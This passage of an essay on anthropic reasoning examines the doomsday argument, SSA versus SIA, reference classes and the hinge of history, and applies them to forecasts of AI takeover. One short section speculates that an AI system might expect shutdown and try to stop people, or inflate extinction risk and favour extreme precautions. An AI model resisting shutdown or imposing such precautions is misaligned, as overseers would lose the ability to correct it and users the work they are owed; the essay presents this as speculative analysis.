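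The humans die in both universes, so the calculation gives them no reason to expect survival. It only implies that whatever kills them probably feels nothing. In *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, Lorec uses this possibility to explain our early position. Lorec expects most civilisations to accidentally create, fairly early, a non-sentient machine that pursues goals and eliminates sentience. Most conscious beings with a civilisation would then live in a young one, as we do.

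Pereira therefore treats our being early as a reason to doubt superintelligence, while Lorec treats it as a reason to expect a takeover by superintelligence. Under both hypotheses, few conscious minds come later, so our being early doesn't favour one over the other. Choosing between them depends on what else we know about machines. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) contains a similar inference from the absence of machines colonising the galaxy. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes a universe in which a randomly chosen observer might well be artificial.

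Uncertainty about machine consciousness also limits the size of the update. Suppose the forecaster in the table thinks that only conscious minds count and gives a 10% chance that the digital minds in her scenarios would lack consciousness. A takeover by unconscious machines is not penalized, so the effective penalty on takeover as a whole is a factor of 10 rather than 500 million. Her probability of catastrophe is then 54%, compared with 18% if she were certain that the machines would be conscious and 85% if she were certain that they would not. Her doubt about consciousness affects the result more than increasing the number of machines by several orders of magnitude would.

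*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) gives reasons to distrust any inference of this form. Lacki imagines that fish outnumber people by a hundred to one and asks whether the fish are conscious. Under SSA, being human would be evidence against fish consciousness by a factor of about 100. But all eight billion people are conscious whether or not the fish are. Lacki says the case would resemble an ordinary random draw only if fish being conscious made most humans unconscious, which is absurd. The same point applies equally to machines that come after us.

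He then applies SSA to solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being. Suppose you give it a probability of one in a billion. About 10¹¹ people have lived, so if they were all conscious, the chance of being you in particular was about 10⁻¹¹. If only you are conscious, that chance was 1. This gives a Bayes factor of 10¹¹, which raises the probability of solipsism to about 99%.

Lacki gives the best reply. If solipsism were true, the only mind could have imagined a life other than yours, such as that of the first human or the 10⁵⁰th. Solipsism loses its advantage once its probability is spread across all the lives that a lone mind could imagine. A defender of the doomsday argument can use this reply, but it doesn't answer the argument that fish aren't conscious, because the theory that only people are conscious already includes you with all your details. Pereira's weighting would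 weaken the evidence against conscious fish, since their minds are presumably small, and strengthen the evidence against conscious superintelligence.

### Choosing the reference class

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* calls dependence on a reference class the biggest problem with doomsday arguments, and asks whether one's class is all humans, all mammals or all philosophers. Lorec asks why anyone would include only *Homo sapiens* and leave out Neanderthals.

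Brewer and colleagues think the problem is only apparent. Suppose their reasoner Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If her reference class is everyone in Wales and the United States, being Welsh is evidence that Wales has a large share of that combined population. With a flat prior, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from one half to three quarters. If her reference class is everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, being Welsh is evidence about Wales's share of that population instead. The two results are answers to different questions, so they don't conflict.

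They treat time in the same way. Alice can estimate the total number of *Homo sapiens* and, separately, the total for the genus *Homo*. A broader class gives her a higher birth rank and a more optimistic forecast for that class. Simpson agrees that each class gives a legitimate estimate of its own total, as long as the choice of class is unbiased. He thinks the classes look suspicious only because we can see past landmarks but not future ones, so we notice only the classes we have recently joined.

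This answer works when the classes lead to forecasts about different totals. It doesn't resolve the conflict in the table, where each outcome specifies both the number of people and the number of machines. Takeover is a single hypothesis with a single prior, yet its posterior is 83% with one class and about one in 57 million with the other. Brewer and colleagues require the class to be at least as wide as the question, so somebody asking about machine minds would have to include them in the class.

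Widening the reference class can also change the answer to the same question. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) gives Sleeping Beauty a companion, the Prince, who wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands. Beauty always wakes on Monday, but wakes on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails. If her class contains only her own awakenings, SSA gives heads a probability of one half. If it also includes the Prince's, one of the three awakenings is hers after heads and two of the four are hers after tails, so the probability of heads is two fifths. If it includes the awakenings of a large number of other people, the probability approaches one third.

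Widening the reference class in a similar way nearly removes the doomsday effect. Suppose 10³⁰ observers live elsewhere whatever happens on Earth. Adding 10²⁰ machines increases the total by one part in ten billion, so the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1. The effect returns if other civilisations share our fate. Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, compares two hypotheses of this kind, in which every world that reaches 60 billion people ends with a total of either 120 billion or 1,200 billion. Being the 60-billionth person then favours the smaller total by the usual factor of ten. With a very wide class, the argument therefore depends on how closely other civilisations resemble ours, and we know almost nothing about that.

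In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin instead proposes narrowing the reference class to people who know about the doomsday argument, because animals cannot think about it and most people never have. He dates this class from 1993, when Gott published his version of the argument. When Turchin was writing in 2018, the class was 25 years old, so by Gott's rule it had an even chance of ending by 2043. Turchin notes that many forecasts of a technological singularity or the end of the world fall between 2030 and 2050.

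That agreement is not very impressive, because the date depends on the starting year and on when a person first meets the argument. Turchin says Carter had the idea in 1973, and starting from then would move the date to 2063. Someone who first meets the argument in 2026 and starts from 1993 gets 2059.

Turchin says that such a calculation predicts only the end of the class. The class could end because people lose interest in the argument, or because Wikipedia carries a refutation that everybody accepts. He looked for signs of this and found that web searches for the argument fell by more than half between 2008 and 2017, while the number of scholarly articles stayed fairly steady. He also admits that the class is partly self-refuting, because only people who are surprised to be early belong to it, and people who live later will not be surprised.

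*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, a parody by the writer Gwern, gives an even chance that mentions of the doomsday argument on LessWrong will stop by 2041, because the forum was 16 years old in 2025. Gwern offers this as a reason to relax about AI, and attributes the date's closeness to Turchin's 2043 to "divine benevolence". The table uses Gott's rule to compare these dates with those for larger classes.

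| Reference class | So far | Even chance of ending within |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | hundreds of millions of years | hundreds of millions of years |
| Our species, by age | 200,000 years | 200,000 years |
| People, by number of births | 10¹¹ births | about 700 years, at 140 million births a year |
| People who know the doomsday argument | 25 years in 2018 | 25 years |
| Mentions on LessWrong | 16 years in 2025 | 16 years |

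Nobody would take the last row as a forecast of human extinction. The fourth row looks more ominous than the last only because its members are people, who could all die at once.

### Noonday and infinite predecessors

Lacki criticises Gott's rule with a parable in which a teacher reasons that we shouldn't expect to live at the exact centre of history. About 109 billion people have been born, so we would be at the centre if the same number were still to come. The teacher therefore concludes with 95% confidence that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, a conclusion that allows for trillions more people or none at all.

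This "Noonday Argument" is as valid as Gott's, since a random position in history is no more likely to fall in the middle 5% than in the outer 5%. Lacki generalises it to any point in history, such as a third of the way through. Being close to any chosen point is improbable, and the resulting interval depends on which point we assume we are not near.

But Lacki concedes that the parable doesn't affect the Bayesian version. The likelihood is still 1/N whatever point people measure their rank from, and the penalty on large futures is the same. This is why he turns to solipsism for his main objection.

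In *Our Infinite Predecessors*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) starts from the doomsday reasoning that if only 60 billion humanlike beings have lived so far, many trillions more are unlikely. He then argues that standard physics implies an infinite future in which, after the stars have burned out, rare random fluctuations would occasionally produce people, or even whole galaxies with evolving life. If infinitely many humanlike beings are still to come, it would be astonishing to be among the first 60 billion, so he infers that infinitely many have already lived, before the Big Bang.

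A commenter objects that Schwitzgebel's argument uses a different reference class from the usual doomsday argument. His class is every observer who ever exists, while the usual one is humanity, so humanity could still be close to its end. Schwitzgebel largely agrees, saying that both classes are reasonable and concluding that humanity is doomed but humanlike beings in general are not. The commenter then proposes a third class, all intelligent observers who originate from Earth, including any posthuman descendants. Schwitzgebel accepts this class too, and grants that by the same reasoning it is probably doomed as well.

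He rejects some classes, such as "humans living in 2020 or later". That class seems designed to make us early, so finding ourselves near its beginning shouldn't surprise us. He admits that a general rule for telling natural classes from contrived ones will be hard to state. The commenter also questions the physics, because dark energy is poorly understood and the universe might not last forever.

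The reversal is weak for humanity, because we have independent evidence of roughly how many people have lived on Earth. It is stronger for observers in general, whose past is unknown, because someone confident of a vast future can keep that belief and revise their estimate of the past instead. For forecasts of an intelligence explosion, the class that matters most is intelligent observers from Earth. This class includes both the machines in a takeover and the digital minds in a flourishing future, so the calculation lowers the probability of both outcomes.

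### An AI's own place in the sequence

An AI system could apply the same reasoning to itself. Suppose it counts only AI systems as observers, and their number doubles every year. The total number that have ever existed then also doubles every year. Gott's rule gives an even chance that the sequence of AIs will end within a year, and a 95% chance that it will end within a little over four years. The result is nearly the same whether the system counts trained models, running copies or single conversations, as long as they all grow at the same rate.

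For a person who counts human births, the same rule gives an even chance that humanity ends within about 700 years. She and the AI could agree on every population figure and growth rate and still make different forecasts, because each counts only beings like itself. If the AI counted people and AIs together, its forecast would cover both, and rapid growth in the number of AIs would bring the predicted end closer for humans too.

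Such a belief could affect what the system does even if the reasoning is wrong. An AI that wanted to keep running might expect people to shut AIs down soon, and so might try to stop them. An AI that wanted to protect people might count both groups, greatly overestimate the risk of human extinction, and favour extreme precautions. These possibilities are speculative, and they depend on the AI accepting SSA and letting it override more direct evidence about what people intend to do.

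## The rival sampling rule that removes the effect

Under SSA, the forecaster who was 99% confident of flourishing ends up at about one in five million, because she divides each future's probability by the number of people in it. Under SIA, she first multiplies by the same number, so her confidence remains at 99%.

### How the two factors cancel

Let P(h) be the prior probability of some future h, and let N be the number of people who ever live if h comes about. SIA multiplies P(h) by N, and your birth rank multiplies it by 1/N. Olum combines the two factors, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

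P(h, given your rank) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(h) = P(h)

The table applies this to the earlier illustration, with a catastrophe after 2 × 10¹¹ births or a flourishing future of 10²⁰ people.

| | Catastrophe | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Multiplied by N, because you exist | 2 × 10⁹ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Multiplied by 1/N, because of your rank | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The middle row gives odds of about 50 billion to one, the same odds that Thomas's principle required for someone who doesn't know where in history she lives. Learning her birth rank restores her original odds of 99 to 1, and it restores the original odds for any number of possible futures that reach her rank.

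Under SIA, as Carlsmith (2022) states it in *A Stranger Priority?*, you multiply each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who have exactly your evidence. Under SSA, you multiply instead by the fraction of your reference class that has your evidence. Catastrophe and flourishing each contain one person with your memories and birth rank, so SIA multiplies both prior probabilities by 1.

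Under SIA, the result also no longer depends on whether machines count as observers. The forecaster with four possible outcomes began with a 50% probability of catastrophe, and SSA moved her to 18% if machines counted and 85% if they didn't. Under SIA she stays at 50% either way, because each of the four futures contains one person in her position.

Under SIA, someone who starts out 99% confident of catastrophe remains 99% confident, so SIA gives no reason for optimism. It also doesn't refute every anthropic argument. The cancellation doesn't apply to Mogensen's argument from our influence over the long run, and SIA favours universes with many civilisations at our stage, which affects what we should infer from not seeing any.

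### The case for counting possible people

Olum credits Dennis Dieks with first discussing the idea behind SIA. In *Reasoning about the future* (2007), Dieks reaches the cancellation without assuming SIA. He argues that your beliefs about humanity's future should change drastically if you forget the date, and change back when you learn it again. Without the date, as far as you know, you might be living in any century, including many that will have people only if humanity lasts a very long time. A long future should therefore seem more probable to you until you learn the date again.

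The doomsday argument includes the second change but not the first. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005), a preprint of the same paper, Dieks blames this on the assumption that our ordinary probability judgements don't already reflect our place in history. Thomas makes a similar point about priors that already take a person's position for granted.

Olum argues more directly that we should treat possible people as we treat actual ones. In another version of his numbered-room experiment, God creates the people. If God creates both the group of ten and the group of a thousand, Olum, Leslie and Bostrom all agree that someone in one of the first ten rooms is equally likely to be in either group. If God instead tosses a fair coin and creates only one of the groups, only Olum still considers the two equally likely for that person.

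His strongest argument against them varies the number of people created. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number, which you know. If heads produces nobody, you can be certain of tails, because you exist. If heads produces one person, SIA gives heads a probability of about one in ten billion, but SSA gives it one half. Under SSA the probability stays at one half however few people heads produces, then falls to zero when the number goes from one to none. Pereira notices the same jump and finds it jarring but possibly not fatal.

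SSA's answer also depends on things that seem irrelevant. If God tosses the coin many times, there will be many groups of each size, and a believer in SSA gets nearly even odds, as Olum does. The same happens after a single toss if the coin is a quantum device and the many-worlds interpretation is correct, because both results then occur. Olum finds it strange that the risk of a disaster depends on how we interpret quantum mechanics.

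A similar cancellation occurs in ordinary physics. Suppose you find a radioactive nucleus in your laboratory and work out its age. You can infer only that it has lasted this long. Gott's reasoning would favour short lifetimes, because you would be less likely to catch a long-lived nucleus so early in its life. But long-lived nuclei are also more likely to be around for you to find, and the two effects cancel. This is uncontroversial, but the nuclei all exist, so the example doesn't settle how to treat people who may never exist.

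Olum uses the same effect to explain why Gott did well at predicting the runs of Broadway shows. Gott's prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten in run length, but shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 most often ran for about 50 to 100 days. He also ignored that long-running shows are more likely to be playing when somebody checks. For shows that had already run a long time, the two mistakes roughly offset each other. For one recently opened show, his rule gave a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the figure in Olum's data was 78%.

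Carlsmith offers a picture of what SIA assumes, though he doesn't find it fully satisfying. In it, God draws people from a hat containing all the possible people who would have your evidence, including you. The more people God draws, the more likely you are to be drawn.

Simpson thinks this kind of reasoning is a fallacy. If all you know about a lottery is that the numbers 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36 once came up, you shouldn't infer that there have been many draws. That combination is very improbable, but you picked it out after it came up. If you had written the numbers down beforehand, their coming up would be evidence of many draws. In effect, believers in SIA compare you to numbers on a ticket bought in advance, while Simpson compares you to whatever numbers came up. It is hard to see what observation could show which of them is right.

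### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies one with a trillion trillion trillion. The physical evidence favors neither theory, and a simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists that they don't need to run it, because the second theory implies a trillion times more observers and is therefore about a trillion times more likely to be true.

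SIA does imply this. If the physicists ran the experiment anyway and it favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the larger one by a million to one. Bostrom adds that SIA makes an infinite universe certain if it has any nonzero prior probability, although most people would regard whether the universe is infinite as a question for astronomers.

The factor of a trillion remains because the philosopher doesn't know which of the many observers in her position she is. The doomsday reasoner knows his birth rank, which cancels the factor. *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (Bradley, 2005) defends Bostrom's use of this difference against Bradley Monton, who had tried to construct a doomsday argument that didn't require knowing one's birth rank.

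Leslie's objection uses an example closer to everyday science. Suppose an astronomer proposes that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and we discover that the Sun is at that distance. Surely this favours her theory over one on which planets are everywhere. Under SIA, the discovery only brings the two theories back to even odds, because SIA gave the theory with planets everywhere a large advantage beforehand. Olum accepts this result and admits that it is quite counterintuitive.

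Olum also thinks the presumptuous philosopher is right, provided the two theories are equally plausible before anyone counts observers. But he sees a danger in letting a theory gain probability just by predicting more observers. A crank might claim that every planet has an unimaginably large number of copies on "other planes", and under SIA that number could outweigh any ordinary doubt. Olum compares this with a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust in him must shrink as the promise grows. Perhaps the prior probability of a theory should likewise shrink in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage SIA gives the larger theory.

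But applying the same penalty to human futures would bring the doomsday argument back. If a future of N people has a prior proportional to 1/N, SIA multiplies it by N and conditioning on birth rank divides it by N, which leaves the large future with the same tiny probability it started with. Anyone who wants to use Olum's suggestion therefore needs a reason to penalise large universes but not large futures.

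Carlsmith would reluctantly accept the philosopher's conclusion, mainly because SSA leads to equally presumptuous ones. Suppose Earth is at the centre of a huge sphere of inhabited space, everyone elsewhere can tell they are not at the centre, and two theories disagree about the sphere's size. Each theory includes one Earth, so a believer in SIA tells the physicists to do the experiment. Under SSA, being at the centre is much more surprising if the sphere is large, so a believer in SSA says the experiment is unnecessary. Carlsmith also thinks it unfair to imagine the philosopher losing bet after bet, because that will almost never happen if SIA is correct.

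### Adam, Eve and a rolling boulder

SSA gives plausible answers in simple cases. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) describes a hundred prisoners in separate cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. If you are one of the prisoners, it seems right to be 90% confident that your cell is blue, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, 90% of them win. SIA gives the same answer, however, so the case for preferring SSA rests mostly on examples like the presumptuous philosopher.

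Bostrom's paper also contains some of the worst results for SSA. Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them they can have sex without worrying, because if Eve gets pregnant, they will have been the first two people out of billions, which would be extremely improbable. If she doesn't, they are the only people who ever live. If the chance of pregnancy starts out even, SSA reduces it to less than one in a billion.

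In another version, the couple have a reliable way of conceiving and Adam is tired of hunting. They resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of this is normally one in ten thousand. But if having a child would lead to, say, ten billion descendants, then under SSA the odds that a deer will appear are about 500,000 to 1. They can even apply the method to the past, by resolving to have a child unless the queen of spades is already on top of a deck that Adam shuffled that morning.

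Under SIA, the chance of a deer stays at one in ten thousand, because Adam and Eve exist whether or not they have descendants.

Bostrom argues that the results are less bizarre than they look. Even if SSA gives Adam good reason to expect a deer, he says, it doesn't follow that Adam has magical powers or that strange coincidences would have occurred if the couple had gone through with the plan. Olum finds the distinctions this requires so strained that he would rather reject the reasoning behind the cases. Bostrom may be right about causation, but Adam still forecasts a deer with near certainty, which is a serious problem for anyone interested in forecasts.

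In Carlsmith's version, a boulder is rolling toward a puppy. You resolve that unless the boulder swerves, you will press a button that creates a trillion people. Under SSA, you should then expect it to swerve. He admits that SIA has a milder problem. Suppose that if the boulder swerves, a machine will create a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms, and you are about to enter such a room. Before you go in, under SIA you should expect the puppy to die. Once you are inside, you should think it almost certainly survived, because far more people with your evidence exist if it did. You can therefore predict that you will soon become confident of something you now think is false. Carlsmith considers this less serious because you would never expect beforehand that the trick would save the puppy.

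Bostrom rejects SIA, but he doesn't accept the doomsday argument either, as he says on his Anthropic Preprint Archive. He avoids the argument by letting the reference class change with what you know. Suppose God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person in a red jacket, and if it lands tails, he creates that person and a million people in blue jackets. While the lights are off, your class is everybody in the dark, and the probability of heads is one half. When the lights come on and you see a red jacket, your class shrinks to people who can see that theirs is red, and the probability of heads is still one half.

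Carlsmith objects that seeing the jacket rules out a million people you could have been after tails but nobody you could have been after heads, so by ordinary Bayesian standards it has to change the odds. He suspects that Bostrom redraws the reference class to get the answers he wants. It is hard to see an independent reason for redrawing it at that moment.

Neither rule has prevailed, partly because experiments can't decide between them. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that the long-run frequencies depend on whether you count tosses or people. If heads creates one person and tails creates two, about half of all tosses land heads, but only a third of the people are created by heads. Counting tosses supports SSA and counting people supports SIA. When competing hypotheses imply the same number of observers, the two rules usually agree,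 so success in ordinary science doesn't favour either.

Each side is left weighing the implausible implications of its own rule against those of the other. Carlsmith hopes somebody will find a better theory, but suspects that SIA's attractions are closely tied to its faults. Pereira proposes reasoning as if every equally plausible alternative were real somewhere. This gives the same answers as SIA for a coin toss, since both results then occur, but it doesn't remove the doomsday argument.

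For forecasting an intelligence explosion, SIA's faults seem easier to accept than SSA's, because its strangest results are mostly about the size of the universe. SSA's strangest results concern events in the forecaster's near future, such as whether a coin lands heads or an animal walks past. A forecaster can also divide her confidence between the two rules, though that adds complications.

### Simpson's urns

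Simpson claims that the doomsday argument holds even if SIA is true. In his model, each civilisation is an urn, and its members are balls numbered in order of birth. Somebody pours the balls from every urn into one large urn and draws a single ball, numbered r. The question is how many balls were in its original urn.

Simpson agrees that the chance of drawing from an urn is proportional to its size N, and that this cancels the 1/N chance of drawing a particular number from that urn. But he finds another factor, 1/μ, where μ is the average number of balls per urn. In his example, twenty balls are spread across ten urns and the ball drawn is number 3. One arrangement contains five balls numbered 3 and another contains only one, so drawing a 3 is five times as likely under the first. If most balls are in very large urns, few of them can have low numbers.

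He then assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, which has a minimum size, many civilisations near it and a long tail of much larger ones. He doesn't know the minimum, so he gives every factor of ten the same prior probability. This gives a posterior proportional to 1/N², as does Gott's Bayesian version. After r births, the probability that history ends within the next b births is b/(r + b).

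With 10¹¹ births so far and 140 million a year, that comes to 0.14% for the coming year. Simpson allows the number of past births to be wrong by a factor of three either way, and estimates an annual risk of about 0.2% and a 13% chance that humanity won't survive this century. The annual figure is close to births per year divided by births so far, and its calculation uses no information about weapons, diseases or machines.

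Whether Simpson's result holds under SIA depends on his assumption that the total number of observers in the universe is independent of how large civilisations are, so a universe with larger civilisations has correspondingly fewer of them. He argues that SIA's preference for universes with more observers then makes no difference, because many small civilisations can supply those observers as easily as a few large ones.

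Suppose that either all civilisations end after 2 × 10¹¹ births or all end after 10²⁰, and that the universe contains 10²⁶ observers in both cases. There are then a million civilisations if they are large and 500 trillion if they are small, and each includes one person with our birth rank. SIA therefore favours small civilisations by a factor of 500 million, as SSA does.

Now suppose there are a million civilisations in both cases. A million people have our birth rank whether civilisations are large or small, so SIA gives even odds and the doomsday effect disappears. This assumption seems more natural, because the number of civilisations presumably depends on how many planets are suitable for life and how often intelligence evolves there, and neither has much to do with how long civilisations last.

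With the number of civilisations fixed, the total number of observers is proportional to μ, so SIA's extra weight cancels Simpson's 1/μ. His other assumptions then give a posterior proportional to 1/N instead of 1/N². A forecast from this posterior requires choosing a largest possible total. If that maximum is 10²⁰, the probability that humanity ends before 2 × 10¹¹ births is about 3%, compared with 50% in Simpson's model, and the risk for the coming year falls from 0.14% to about 0.007%. These lower figures still depend heavily on the prior, so they aren't good estimates either, but they show that Simpson's 0.2% does not generally hold under SIA.

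Simpson also objects that SIA leads everyone who uses it to believe that they live unusually early, when most people can't belong to a small minority. But SIA has this effect only on people whose prior already favours a long future. If half of all civilisations are short and half are long, SIA gives someone with our birth rank even odds of living in a long one, and exactly half the people with that rank do. People born much later in the long civilisations know their own birth ranks and don't think they are early.

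### Armstrong's bet on survival

Armstrong stops assigning anthropic probabilities and instead works out which decisions are correct. In his anthropic decision theory, you keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, work out whose choices are linked to yours, and choose whatever does best by your own values. The theory uses only self-confirming links, which hold if the people involved believe in them. For instance, if two identical people each believe they will choose alike, they will. If they each believe they will choose differently, they will still choose alike because they reason in the same way, so that belief is not self-confirming.

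He begins with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total gain, she should pay up to 67p, because she buys twice when the coin lands tails. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, she should pay up to 50p. She thinks the coin is fair in both cases, but 67p is also what someone would pay who gave tails a probability of two thirds, as SIA does, and 50p is what someone would pay who gave it one half, as SSA does.

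The presumptuous philosopher's bets work the same way. He bets at even odds if he is selfish, but if he cares equally about all his counterparts, he accepts enormous odds on the larger universe, because every one of them wins if he is right.

To analyse the doomsday argument, Armstrong imagines a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability occurs. Suppose that probability is 99%, and that 10²⁰ people will live if humanity survives and 2 × 10¹¹ if it doesn't. A total utilitarian wants the most total welfare, while an average utilitarian wants the highest average welfare across everyone who ever lives.

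| | Survival coupon | Unrelated coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total gain | £0.99 | £0.99 |
| Expected average gain per person | £9.9 × 10⁻²¹ | £5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The total utilitarian is indifferent between the two coupons. The average utilitarian values the unrelated coupon about five million times as much, because it might pay out in a world with few people, where a pound does more to raise the average. She would pay at most about a five-millionth of a pound for the survival coupon, just as if she believed the doomsday calculation. But both think humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, so Armstrong concludes that her apparent fear of doom is a quirk of average utilitarianism.

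In his account, the arbitrary choice of reference class, meaning whom to count as an observer like oneself, also becomes a choice about whose welfare to include. If Beauty's average includes many people outside the experiment, the price she will pay rises from 50p toward 67p, much as SSA's answers approach SIA's when the reference class grows.

The theory is more useful to someone placing a bet than to someone making a forecast, because it takes the 99% as given, and a defender of the doomsday argument would dispute that number. Carlsmith would also rather settle what to believe first and deal with awkward bets separately, in a theory of decisions. Still, Armstrong's example shows the risk of inferring beliefs from bets. A person may be reluctant to bet on humanity's survival because of how she values a pound in a crowded future.

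## The prior probability of living at a decisive time

If an intelligence explosion happens in our lifetimes, people alive today could be important as well as early in history. If it determines how a civilisation of 10²⁰ minds turns out, a few billion people will have had a chance to influence the result, and nobody born later will have a comparable one. One response is that the prior probability of this is so low that the forecast must be wrong. Another is to accept the forecast and conclude that humanity will probably die out.

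The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread across the galaxy. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two views that could support Parfit's claim. The first, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that we live in a "time of perils" because we have the power to destroy ourselves and have not yet learned to control it. The second, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that somebody will soon build a machine more intelligent than people, and whoever controls it, or the machine itself, will impose lasting values on the rest of history.

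### Influence per unit of resources

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them. His reason is practical. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who care about the distant future have a strong reason to invest and let somebody else spend the proceeds. The main reason to spend now would be that the present offers unusually good opportunities.

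On this definition, people's influence depends on both what they could do and what they know. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if she never tried. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to shape the whole human future was not influential, because he had no way of knowing that they would. An intelligence explosion this century could likewise determine humanity's future without making anyone alive today influential, if nobody understands how to affect the outcome.

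In MacAskill's version of the hinge-of-history hypothesis, an astronomical number of people will live, and we are among the most influential of them. He suggests taking "most influential" to mean the top million.

### One in a million trillion

MacAskill uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to set a prior probability of living at a decisive time. If n people ever live, your chance of being among the m most influential is m/n, just as a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. He estimates that a trillion trillion (10²⁴) people are still to come if humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion, about the chance of drawing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to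 come, it is one in 100 million.

He accepts that evidence can overcome a low prior, but thinks the informal arguments for the hinge are far too weak to do it. He also finds the hypothesis "fishy". If you deal a pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it, and if you conclude that you are one of the most influential people in history, you should suspect a mistake in your reasoning. Some people would instead suspect that they live in a simulation. The mistake is easy to make because the events around us are more vivid than those of the past or future. More than two thousand years ago, the philosopher Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify China was the one moment in ten thousand ages.

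A weaker claim is that our time is enormously influential but not the most influential. MacAskill replies that if a later time offers better opportunities, we should be saving for it. He adds that the weaker claim doesn't fit the Bostrom–Yudkowsky view, on which the arrival of superintelligence decides everything that follows. Anyone who can't believe that we are at that moment therefore has to reject their account.

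Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, quotes a 2019 draft of MacAskill's argument that counts centuries instead of people. MacAskill takes a trillion years as the end of time and gives civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. The expected number of centuries is then a million, so he puts the prior probability that our century is the most influential at one in a million. The later chapter counts people and makes the vast future part of the hypothesis, which avoids a mistake in the draft.

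### Averaging over short and long futures

If civilisation lasts exactly n more centuries, a uniform prior gives each of them a 1/n chance of being the most influential. When the length is uncertain, you have to average 1/n over the possible lengths, which can give a very different result from dividing 1 by the average length.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that this century is the last and a 99% chance that civilisation lasts a million centuries. The average is about 990,000 centuries, so the draft's method gives this century a prior of about one in a million. But if this is the last century, no later one can be more influential. The prior that ours is the most influential century from now on must therefore be at least 1%, which is ten thousand times higher than the draft's figure.

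Mogensen applies the correction to people, and credits William Kiely with similar points in online discussion. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential of them is the expected value of 1/N, not one divided by the expected value of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 10% of 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

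Mogensen also objects to making a vast future part of the hypothesis. Parfit's hinge is a time when our survival is in doubt, but in MacAskill's version, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge would also know that humanity survives, so preventing extinction would not be urgent. Mogensen would require only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, and the prior for that version is no longer tiny.

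The correction is right, but nearly all the probability it restores is for futures in which humanity is about to die out. If the other 90% goes to a future with 10²⁴ people, the prior that we are among their million most influential is still about 10⁻¹⁸. A forecaster who expects people alive today to bring about a flourishing future needs a different reply.

### Being decisive, given that we are early

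A uniform prior suits somebody who has no idea when she lives. Suppose a company will employ 100,000 people before it closes. If all you know is that you work there, SSA puts the chance that you are among the ten people who shape it most at one in 10,000. If you then learn that you were the third person it hired, you should raise that figure, but SSA doesn't determine by how much. That depends on how much influence early employees usually have.

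We are in a similar position, because we know we are among the first 10¹¹ people. The table splits the prior for a future of 10²⁴ people into two steps, on the assumption that the million most influential people are all among those first 10¹¹.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| You are among the first 10¹¹ people | 10⁻¹³ |
| You are among the million most influential, given that you are among the first 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
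| Both | 10⁻¹⁸ |

The result equals MacAskill's prior, and thirteen of its eighteen orders of magnitude come from the improbability of being early. But if the future is that large, we already know that we are early. Given that, the chance that we are decisive is one in 100,000, or about 8% if influence belongs to a whole generation of eight billion people.

These figures assume that the decisive period comes early, within the first 10¹¹ births. If the probability of that is q, the chance that our generation is the decisive one is about 8% of q, or 0.8% if q is 10%. A uniform prior over all 10²⁴ people makes q only 10⁻¹³, which lowers the chance to about 10⁻¹⁴. So the argument from the uniform prior requires near certainty that decisive periods do not come early in a long history.

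MacAskill himself gives good reasons to doubt that. Humanity still lives on one planet, where anyone can communicate with almost anyone else instantly and a given sum of money is a much larger share of the total than in an interstellar civilisation. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He says that if you think there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, you should think there is at least a 10% chance that we are living among the most influential 10,000 years.

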